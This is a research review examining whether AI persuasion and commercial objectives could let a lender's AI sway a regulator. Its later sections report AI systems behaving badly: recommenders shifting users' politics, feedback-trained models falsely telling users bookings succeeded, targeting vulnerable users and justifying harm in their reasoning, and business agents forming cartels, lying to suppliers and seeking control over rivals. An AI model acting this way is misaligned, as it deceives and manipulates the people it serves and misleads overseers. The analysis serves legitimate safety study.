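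This is better evidence than a survey score because it measures real customers' choices. But those who received the new messages also saw more variety, which could explain some of the gain, and the credit card result was only marginally significant. Oliver Wyman, the consultancy that employs the paper's first 12 authors, funded the work. Experiments disagree on whether using knowledge about a person makes a political message more persuasive to them.

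### Would predicting groups be enough?

A company can estimate how borrowers respond to a request by taking a large group of similar borrowers, sending the request to a random half and comparing the two halves. This gives only the group's average response, because nobody can observe what the same borrower would do both with and without the request. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025) describes a system that uses this kind of reasoning to choose messages by how much they change a business result. Its developers tried it on four products in a large application.

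Suppose the lender finds that, among a million borrowers who recently paid a late fee, 0.1% write to the regulator without being asked and 1.1% write if asked. Asking all of them would produce about 10,000 extra letters. The system wouldn't know which 10,000 borrowers it had persuaded, but it wouldn't need to. In the Southern California case, about 20,000 comments alarmed an agency that normally received a handful. If borrowers without late fees reacted badly to the request, the system could avoid asking them.

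Group-level prediction could therefore be enough where the risk works through customers, public comments or votes, because only the total matters and mistakes about individuals can cancel out. The lender already sends millions of reminders and can use each one as a small experiment. A company with poor digital twins could still learn what influences large groups of people, so Peng's results are less reassuring than they seem.

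Twins might also help predict how groups respond, but their errors don't all cancel out. Park's volunteers and their twins took part in the same five published experiments. The twins predicted well which experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made the effects almost five times too large. Five experiments are too few to show that this would hold elsewhere. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) also warn in a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that AI-generated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. A lender could use twins to pick ten promising messages, but would still have to test them on real borrowers to find out whether the campaign was worth its cost.

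Officials are a harder target. A regulator's board might have seven members, and the lender can't run a randomized trial on a million people like its chair. It needs to know what would persuade that one person, possibly in a single meeting. The system could probably predict each member's current position from their past speeches and decisions on the subject, as an experienced lobbyist already can. But in *HugAgent*, models did worst at predicting which argument would change a person's mind.

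None of these studies tested officials making decisions at work. The earlier lobbying calculation assumed that better models of people would double what a $5 million campaign could achieve, but that is still a guess for a campaign aimed at a few officials.

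## Whether knowing a person makes AI more persuasive

Predicting a borrower or an official well would help the lender's system change their minds only if messages based on that knowledge worked better than a good message written for anyone. Many people who warn about AI assume that such messages do work better, because they treat an AI's skill at persuasion and its knowledge of people as one thing. Researchers can separate the two by giving an AI information about some participants but not others, then comparing how far the two groups' opinions move.

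### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. For most of these conversations, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The effects below are measured relative to people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

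| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

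The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Accuracy mattered less, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

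The AI was persuading strangers, so it didn't need to know people well or have a record of their lives to beat the experts. In most of the conversations with a human persuader, the persuader said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these persuaders were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

In a further experiment, participants talked with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect any effect from either kind of conversation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article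 for Forethought, objects that such small gifts may be weak evidence about real donations.

Most of the change in opinions faded too. Among the people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, and the remaining 0.4 could easily be chance.

AI can also change how people feel about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots talk to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9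 points towards her. Tadepalli says the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, but the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested seven models on 19,145 people. In one experiment, talking with an AI raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. A technical fault had left the minimum wage video blank, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect from an earlier experiment. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot, so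 some of the AI's advantage may come from the extra time.

### How much personal information adds

The largest test of personalisation is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and tried three ways of using personal information:

- They put the participant's starting opinion, and a written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
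- They trained models on earlier conversations that included the same information and nine facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party.
- They gave all this information to a second model, which compared at least 12 draft replies and picked the one it predicted would persuade that participant most.

Personalisation made the AI 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. The sample was large enough to show that the gain was probably real, but other changes to the AI increased its persuasiveness much more.

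| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 pp |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (openly available models) | 2.32 pp |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 pp |

Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.30 percentage points. By that rough measure, knowing about the person increased persuasion about as much as adding one or two factual claims.

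In their fourth experiment, Lin and colleagues gave some voters answers that weren't personalised and found no significant difference in persuasion, according to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). Personalisation had looked like the most effective strategy when Lin and colleagues analysed the conversations from their first three experiments. One possible explanation is that people who talk openly about themselves give a chatbot more to personalise its answers with, and are also readier to change their minds. Conversations with more personalisation would then persuade people more even if the personalisation itself had no effect.

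Yazan and colleagues ran their own experiment on a subject nobody could already have an opinion about. They told 407 people about Harborview, an invented city that was considering a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. After participants decided whether to approve this budget, an AI gave them prepared arguments against the experts. For some participants it explained the arguments in terms of their job or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

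The plain version, without tailored explanations or added warmth, was the most persuasive. Adding either one made the AI less persuasive, but adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version. In every version, most participants who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the AI.

This experiment resembles the regulator's situation more closely than a debate about immigration does, because an official may also have to choose between expert advice and an AI's objections on a technical matter. However, the participants weren't officials and had nothing at stake. The tailoring was also clumsy, because the AI announced that it would explain things based on the person's background. A more capable system could use that information without mentioning it.

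### Experiments in which personalisation helped

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported a much more worrying result. When GPT-4 had demographic facts about the people it was debating, it was more persuasive than a human opponent about two-thirds of the time, according to a summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.43 percentage points in the larger study, because it compares an informed AI with a human and so combines the advantage of being an AI with the advantage of having the information. Yazan and colleagues add that the personalised arguments worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones.

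In experiments by Matz and colleagues in 2024, messages that ChatGPT had tailored to a person's psychological profile influenced people more than untailored ones, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate. But some of the results were people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was.

Writing charity appeals for the reader's own group increased donations in one of two experiments. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short social media posts for cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Humans or GPT-4.5 had written the posts, either for everyone or for a group such as older, religious, right-leaning men. In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts written for the reader's group raised no more than general ones. In the second, with 642 people, they raised 13.7%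 of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general posts, a gain of about a quarter of a cent per post.

Both experiments used the same AI posts. The second used new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves, but the gain was not clearly larger for their posts than for the AI's, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two results.

Caffier and colleagues also showed people posts meant for the opposite kind of reader, such as a post for young, secular, left-leaning women shown to an older, religious, right-leaning man. In the first experiment, these posts raised less than the others. This matters because AI often misjudges individuals, as the tests of digital twins showed. If a message that fits the reader gains 1 pp and one that doesn't loses 1 pp, a system that judges people correctly 60% of the time would gain only 0.2 pp on average.

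### Why the results might differ

Message length may explain some of the disagreement. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that an AI that makes many claims may be more likely to make one that appeals to a particular person. An AI that can make 37 claims in a conversation doesn't have to know in advance which will work. A payment reminder or social media post has room for only one or two, so choosing the right one could matter more. That would fit the gains from short messages in Matz's work and Caffier's second experiment.

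Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments on political messages in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Meguellati and colleagues describe the gains from personalisation over a well-written general message as modest. A good general argument, even a short one, may already contain most of what would persuade people.

A conversation also gives the AI information that researchers can't easily withhold. If a borrower writes that a cap would stop her from getting a loan for her car, the AI can answer that worry without any record of her. Both groups in a personalisation experiment therefore receive some tailoring, and the experiment measures only what the information supplied in advance adds. This may be why talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message from it in the *Levers* experiments, while advance information about the person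 added little.

Researchers may also have given their systems the wrong information about people. According to Yazan and colleagues, the psychologists Teeny and Matz argue that personalising by age or party shouldn't help if people don't care much about those traits, and that personality or moral values would work better. An assistant might learn a user's personality and values from years of private conversations. Nobody has yet shown in a large experiment that access to such conversations makes an assistant's political arguments much more persuasive.

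### What short experiments leave out

In these experiments, researchers decided which participants the AI would talk to and when. A real persuader chooses whom to approach and when, and knowing people may help more with those choices than with writing the message.

Suppose the lender invites a million borrowers to discuss the interest-rate cap. If 1% reply and the AI persuades a tenth of them, it wins over 1,000 people. If personalised arguments made it 5% more persuasive, it would win over 1,050. Now suppose the AI instead uses what it knows about each borrower to send the invitation when they are likely to answer, perhaps just after they ask about a bill. If this doubled the replies to 2%, it would win over 2,000 people with the same arguments. The doubling is an assumption, but an experiment that pays everyone to take part couldn't detect an increase in replies.

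Some people are also easier to persuade than others. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 8.7 pp among people who were initially less favourable to a proposal and 3.7 pp among those who were more favourable. Part of this difference may be because people who already agree have less room to become more favourable, but the difference is still far larger than any effect of personalisation in the *Levers* experiments. A system that chose its audience well could gain more than one that tailored its arguments to each person.

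Timing also matters because the effects fade. An effect of 1.9 percentage points after ten months would do little to win lasting public support, but a briefing to the regulator's board has to work only until the board votes. The system can find the date of the vote in a calendar, although it would need a person model to predict which member was likely to waver that week.

#### Long relationships

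An assistant might become more persuasive as it gets to know someone. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested some of the likely effects. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an AI for advice on relationships. One version of the AI remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a detailed survey the participant had completed, and a third had neither.

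Participants noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the AI or, in a test at the end, more willing to accept impossible suggestions. After the first conversation, people with a personalised version were less inclined to follow its advice. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its knowledge of the person can't have been the reason. The researchers think the different instructions they gave the personalised versions may explain it.

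Repeated use had clearer effects. Over the days, people found the chatbot more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and became more inclined to take its advice, whichever version they used. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

Memory may also have encouraged people to talk about themselves. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster when they used the version with memory. If this exploratory result holds up, memory could help an assistant build a better model of a person, even if that model doesn't make the assistant more persuasive. The AI in this study wasn't trying to change anyone's political views. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, a chatbot that did try, by arguing quietly over many conversations, had very little effect.

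*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI could also gain influence through a record of good advice. In its imagined example, a state politician dismisses an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The next time the AI objects, the politician is more likely to listen. The lender's system could gain the regulator's trust in the same way, by giving it accurate figures for three years, and then mislead it in the fourth. The system would need to be right about lending, but might not need to know much about any official.

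Human lobbyists can also benefit from long relationships. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues caution that the AI's lead over human strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. A lobbyist who has dealt honestly with the chair for twenty years might still be more persuasive than the AI.

#### Advertising that people don't notice

Most participants in persuasion experiments know they are discussing a political issue, but a commercial message inside a helpful answer may be harder to recognise. Meguellati and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues tested personalised advertisements in chatbot replies and found that people often missed the unlabelled ones. When the advertisements were labelled, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive.

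These findings give a company a commercial reason to leave the label off. They also mean that asking users whether they have seen any advertising would be a poor way to find out whether they had been shown any. People can fail to notice an advertisement without acting on it, and the summary gives no figures for how many bought something. The advertisements also weren't political. None of these experiments tested messages that were both political and hard to recognise, as the lender's payment reminders would be.

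### Does it work outside experiments?

Like Simon, Tadepalli argues that the main obstacle is getting people to talk. In one campaign before the November 2026 midterm elections, an AI chatbot texted voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations.

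A larger campaign did no better. Before an election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group called Defend Our Courts had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that just over 10,000, or about 0.9%, responded. Few voters have joined these conversations so far, although AI agents can hold thousands in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

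The low response also limits what a campaign can learn. The bots described in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) record what each voter wants and use it to shape later messages, but a voter who ignores the text adds nothing to that record.

Tadepalli offers other evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterms. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT also had little success. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

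The response rates are the strongest part of this case because they measure whether people respond at all, a step that experiments skip. The election results are much weaker evidence, because an AI-generated video isn't a conversation and a few thousand changed votes wouldn't noticeably affect the error in a national set of polls. Tadepalli also deliberately leaves out cases where an AI controls a platform and decides what people see on it.

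Linch reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. He thinks today's AI is more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than a typical professional. He gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, and says he is moderately uncertain.

He also describes contrary evidence from Zurich researchers who secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts did better at changing minds than 98% of users. In OpenAI's own test, where raters compared arguments, the same model's arguments had ranked at about the 78th percentile. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks this makes the test more realistic, because someone using AI to gain power would probably lie too. But people on that forum have already agreed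 to listen, so the result doesn't resolve the doubt about attention.

Many people now start the conversation themselves, so a company that runs a popular assistant doesn't have to get past the 1% reply rate. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Some ask how to vote, and chatbots have got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

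The lender isn't in that position unless it can influence what the assistant says. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the advantage could go to the companies that build and control the most persuasive systems, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. Such a company could reach a huge number of people without knowing anything about individual users.

### What this means for the lender's system

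The experiments weaken the claim that detailed models of people are the main source of danger. AI can already change opinions more than skilled humans can, but very little of this ability has come from information about the person being persuaded, so a company with no customer records could buy most of it.

The earlier lobbying calculation assumed that better person models would double a campaign's effect, which halved the threshold for a rule worth fighting from $250 million to $125 million. In the *Levers* experiments, personalisation increased the AI's effect by only about 5%. With the same increase, the lender's threshold would fall to about $238 million, whereas cheap AI labour alone would lower it to $25 million. So if AI lobbying becomes a danger, the main reason will probably be its low cost.

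As a safeguard, banning the lender from using personal data in its arguments would protect borrowers' privacy but probably make the arguments only slightly less persuasive. Checking the facts in them could help more, since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. A strict limit on the length of submissions might also help, because the AI was no longer more persuasive than the debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. But that result comes from live conversations, and an official can take as long as necessary to read a letter.

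Detailed models of people could still help an AI a great deal in choosing whom to approach and when, especially on a small board. Researchers would have to test this on officials making real decisions, with an AI free to choose its own targets.

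## Whether a commercial objective leads an AI to seek political influence

The lender's system threatens the regulator only if it applies its skills to politics. In the unintended version of the scenario, its managers ask for profit and nobody tells it to seek political influence. A campaign against the cap could raise profit, as the earlier lobbying calculation showed, but AI systems don't do everything that would raise their scores.

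*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* when some behaviour would improve a system's score. It is *revealed* when the system's learning method lets it discover this, and the system *pursues* it by behaving that way. Developers often rely on keeping incentives hidden from the system. For example, a model would score better on its final test if it had memorised the answers, so developers keep the test out of its training data.

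The cap would cost the lender $300 million a year, so there is clearly an incentive to fight it. People disagree about whether a real AI system would discover that incentive and act on it.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The best-known formal argument is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which studies a simplified world called a Markov decision process, with a limited number of states. In each state an agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, and a reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time.

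Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power an agent has in some state, they take many possible reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent could do from there under each one, and average the results:

*power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total reward − reward for already being there)*

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers.

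The theorem is about which actions are optimal. For example, an agent might be able to go left and be switched off, which is one final state, or go right and choose among three other final states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 an optimal agent goes right. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If one action offers a copy of every option another action offers, plus at least one more, then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of arranging them favour the first action as favour the second.

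The proof assumes no instincts, so it partly answers critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who think that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them. In the game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it better to avoid the ghosts, including ones unrelated to the game's real score, because a player who stays alive can still reach many more outcomes.

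The theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't show that trained systems seek power. It covers only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. It also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation. The theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally, while developers choose objectives deliberately and usually try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues suspect that harmless objectives may still be hard to write down, but they didn't prove this. They also say they don't yet understand when an agent that gains power takes it away from others, which is what matters most to a regulator.

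*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the result beyond optimal agents to many kinds of decision-maker that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Most of the dispute is about that condition. A system trained on profit may have learned only habits that earned money during training, such as writing clearly and sending reminders on payday, without working out what else would raise profit.

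The theorem also adds less to the lender's case than readers might expect from its fame. It is most useful when nobody knows what an AI's goal will be, but we already know that the lender's goal is profit, which a cap obviously reduces.

### How a recommender can gain by changing its users

Much of the research on whether systems discover such incentives concerns recommenders, the algorithms that choose which article, video or product to show next. Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, either because it drives the others away or because it changes what people like. Russell's argument about social media feeds rests on the same idea.

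Suppose a recommender will show someone ten items, one at a time. If it leaves the person's tastes alone, it gets an average of 0.4 clicks per item. If it uses the first item to change those tastes, it gets an average of only 0.2 clicks on that item but 0.7 on each later one.

| | First item | Each later item | Total for ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Change the user first | 0.2 | 0.7 | 6.5 |

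A system that looks only one step ahead compares 0.4 with 0.2 and leaves the user alone. A system that plans all ten steps changes the user, and planning two steps is enough for this, because the total after two items is already 0.9 if it changes the user and 0.8 if it doesn't.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning system would find such a strategy. Their recommender showed each simulated user 30 political articles in a row, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. The researchers programmed partisan users to become more likely to click on their own side's articles after being shown one from the other side.

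The recommender learned to get clicks by shifting users' political views. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their political leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it returned to left-wing articles and got clicks from users who had moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to shift centrists' views, so it showed them what they already liked.

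So a system with no political goal changed people's politics because doing so earned clicks. But it pushed the left further left and the right further right, which wouldn't consistently help any party or lender. The researchers had also built the polarising effect into the simulation. A crude alternative, which picked articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as many clicks. A company might therefore lose little by avoiding manipulation, but repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative strategy.

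*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders that plan ahead with ones that don't, again using simulated users. It measured engagement and how much users would have valued the same items if their preferences had never changed.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original preferences |
|---|---|---|
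| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 |

In one study, an AI system that planned ahead raised engagement by almost a third, but only by making users like things they would not have valued at all before. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would raise engagement, and they note that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation happens on real platforms.

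### Can designers remove the incentive?

The simplest fix is to make the system short-sighted. This works completely in the ten-item example, though the system gets 2.5 fewer clicks per user. It works only partly in Carroll's simulation, where the short-sighted recommender still moved users in the same direction, but less far.

Training an AI to care only about immediate reward can also fail if the training process copies whichever AIs score best. Krueger and colleagues gave learners a game in which one action lost half a point immediately but added a full point to the next step's score. They trained each learner to care only about the current step, and a learner trained alone ignored the later gain, as intended. But when they trained groups of learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, many learners gave up points to earn more later. No individual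 learner had started planning ahead, but those that happened to take the action scored better and were copied.

Companies do much the same when they test several versions of a product. Suppose the lender tries 20 versions of its reminder system for three months and keeps the four that earn the most. Each version may be aimed only at getting the next payment. But if one happens to make borrowers blame the regulator, and those borrowers stay with the lender longer, the lender will keep that version without knowing why it did well.

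Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by constantly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This mostly worked in their simple tests but failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation.

Training an AI system on short-term results should make a deliberate political campaign harder to learn. A payment reminder brings in money within days, so a system can test thousands of wordings, but a regulator may vote on a rate cap only once in ten years, which leaves almost no room for trial and error. A system that turned to politics would more likely do so by reasoning from what it already knew about companies and governments. Training it only on short-term results might not prevent that if its instructions asked for the highest profit over five years.

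#### Penalties for changing people

A designer could instead subtract points whenever the system changes someone's preferences. In the ten-item example, the system scores higher by leaving the user's preferences alone if the penalty is more than 2.5 clicks. Carroll and colleagues' penalty worked well in simulation, but it cut engagement by about 30% compared with planning without a penalty, to slightly below the short-sighted recommender's level. A company paid by the click would therefore need a strong reason to use such a penalty.

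It is also hard to decide which changes to penalise. People often change their minds for good reasons, and Krueger and colleagues warn against preventing changes that come from sound arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues compared users' preferences with their original ones and with those they would have developed if shown items at random. Random items are a rough stand-in for having no recommender, and the researchers call their measures preliminary.

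The penalty also requires a good model of each person, because to know how much it has changed someone, the system must predict how that person would have developed without it. Taking away the lender's data on its borrowers would therefore make this safeguard harder to build.

#### Objectives that ignore the gains

Another approach gives the system no credit for clicks it gains by changing people. Suppose the designer scores each item by how likely the *original* user would have been to click on it. Changing the user still loses the system 0.2 clicks at the start, but later items now count for at most 0.4 each. The total is at most 3.8, less than the 4.0 the system gets by leaving the user alone.

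Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a version of this that rewards predicted engagement instead of real engagement. The main problem they describe is that someone who becomes interested in politics independently will keep seeing very little political news, because the system relies on an old model of that person. To update the model safely, the designer has to separate changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway, which they consider an unsolved problem.

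The same idea might work better for the lender than for a news feed. An outside body could estimate a 60% chance that the regulator adopts the cap, and the system's profit forecasts would have to use that figure whatever the system did. A $5 million campaign would then appear in its calculations as a $5 million loss. There are far fewer rules than users, so making these estimates is realistic. But the lender would give up an expected gain of $25 million, and would probably do so only if the law required it.

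Removing an incentive is also different from forbidding the behaviour, as Krueger and colleagues point out. The lender's reminders could still turn borrowers against the regulator by accident, although the system would have nothing to gain from it.

### Language models trained on approval and sales

Unlike recommenders, which choose from existing material, the lender's system writes its own. In two sets of experiments, researchers have trained language models on the kind of feedback a business might use.

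In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to get a thumbs up from simulated users. They started with models already trained to behave safely, mainly a small version of Meta's Llama 3. The users asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, or opinions on politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When the booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever they seemed to believe, however extreme.

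The result most relevant to the lender came from the emotional support conversations. Williams and colleagues made only some users *gameable*, meaning they would reward the model for encouraging things like drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Among five million borrowers, 2% would be 100,000 people, but an inspector who read a few dozen random conversations could easily find none involving these borrowers.

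These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short horizon offered no protection. The researchers also tried other safeguards:

- Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little for the emotional support model, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which could have given its developers false confidence.
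- Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the model that could no longer learn to lie learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.
- Reading the model's private reasoning was less revealing than one might hope. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user.

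The last finding makes inspecting the system's reasoning a less reliable way to catch slanted briefings. The lender's system, for example, might write that it was helping officials avoid a harmful mistake.

Language models played all the users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that real people wouldn't always respond the same way, but argue that the results matter even if only a small minority would. The model also sought only users' approval, and its political answers flattered people on every side, as the click-seeking recommender's articles had.

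El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested an objective closer to a commercial one. They had two small language models write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions and, in one variant, on the readers' comments too. The results below are for that variant. A separate AI judged how often the messages were harmful.

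| Task and model | Wins against its untrained version | Harmful behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims about the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
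| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen's social media posts. In absolute terms, that is about three more posts containing disinformation per hundred, and the other increases in the table are smaller. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Small increases can still matter at the lender's scale. If it sent five million messages a month, a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% would add 16,000 misleading messages a month.

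The harm came from small changes in wording that readers preferred. One trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the description of a candidate from defending the Constitution to fighting "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. Real people also preferred the trained model's sales texts, choosing them in 520 of El and Zou's 925 paired comparisons (56%).

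This study is the closest experimental match to the lender's payment reminders, because selecting for what worked produced more divisive political language without any plan to divide people. But El and Zou had given the model the goal of winning an election. The models trained on sales made more misleading claims about products, and the study contains no evidence that they began to write about politics.

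### AI agents told to make money

An agent running a whole business has more ways to raise profit than a model that only writes advertisements. *Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced a test of whether an AI could keep doing a simple job, running a simulated vending machine, for a long time. Early agents often got worse as a run went on. Newer agents, whose goal is to finish with as much money as possible, do much better, and Andon Labs, which runs the tests, now also reports how they treat suppliers, customers and rivals.

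Several of Anthropic's Claude models have behaved badly in these simulations. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but did so less often than earlier models and made less money. The later Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer.

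One of Fable 5's plans resembles the lender's story more closely than any cartel does. Fable 5 decided to sell stock to a competitor so that it could dictate his prices, and described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Nobody had asked it to control another business, so this was instrumental influence, although the target was a rival rather than a government.

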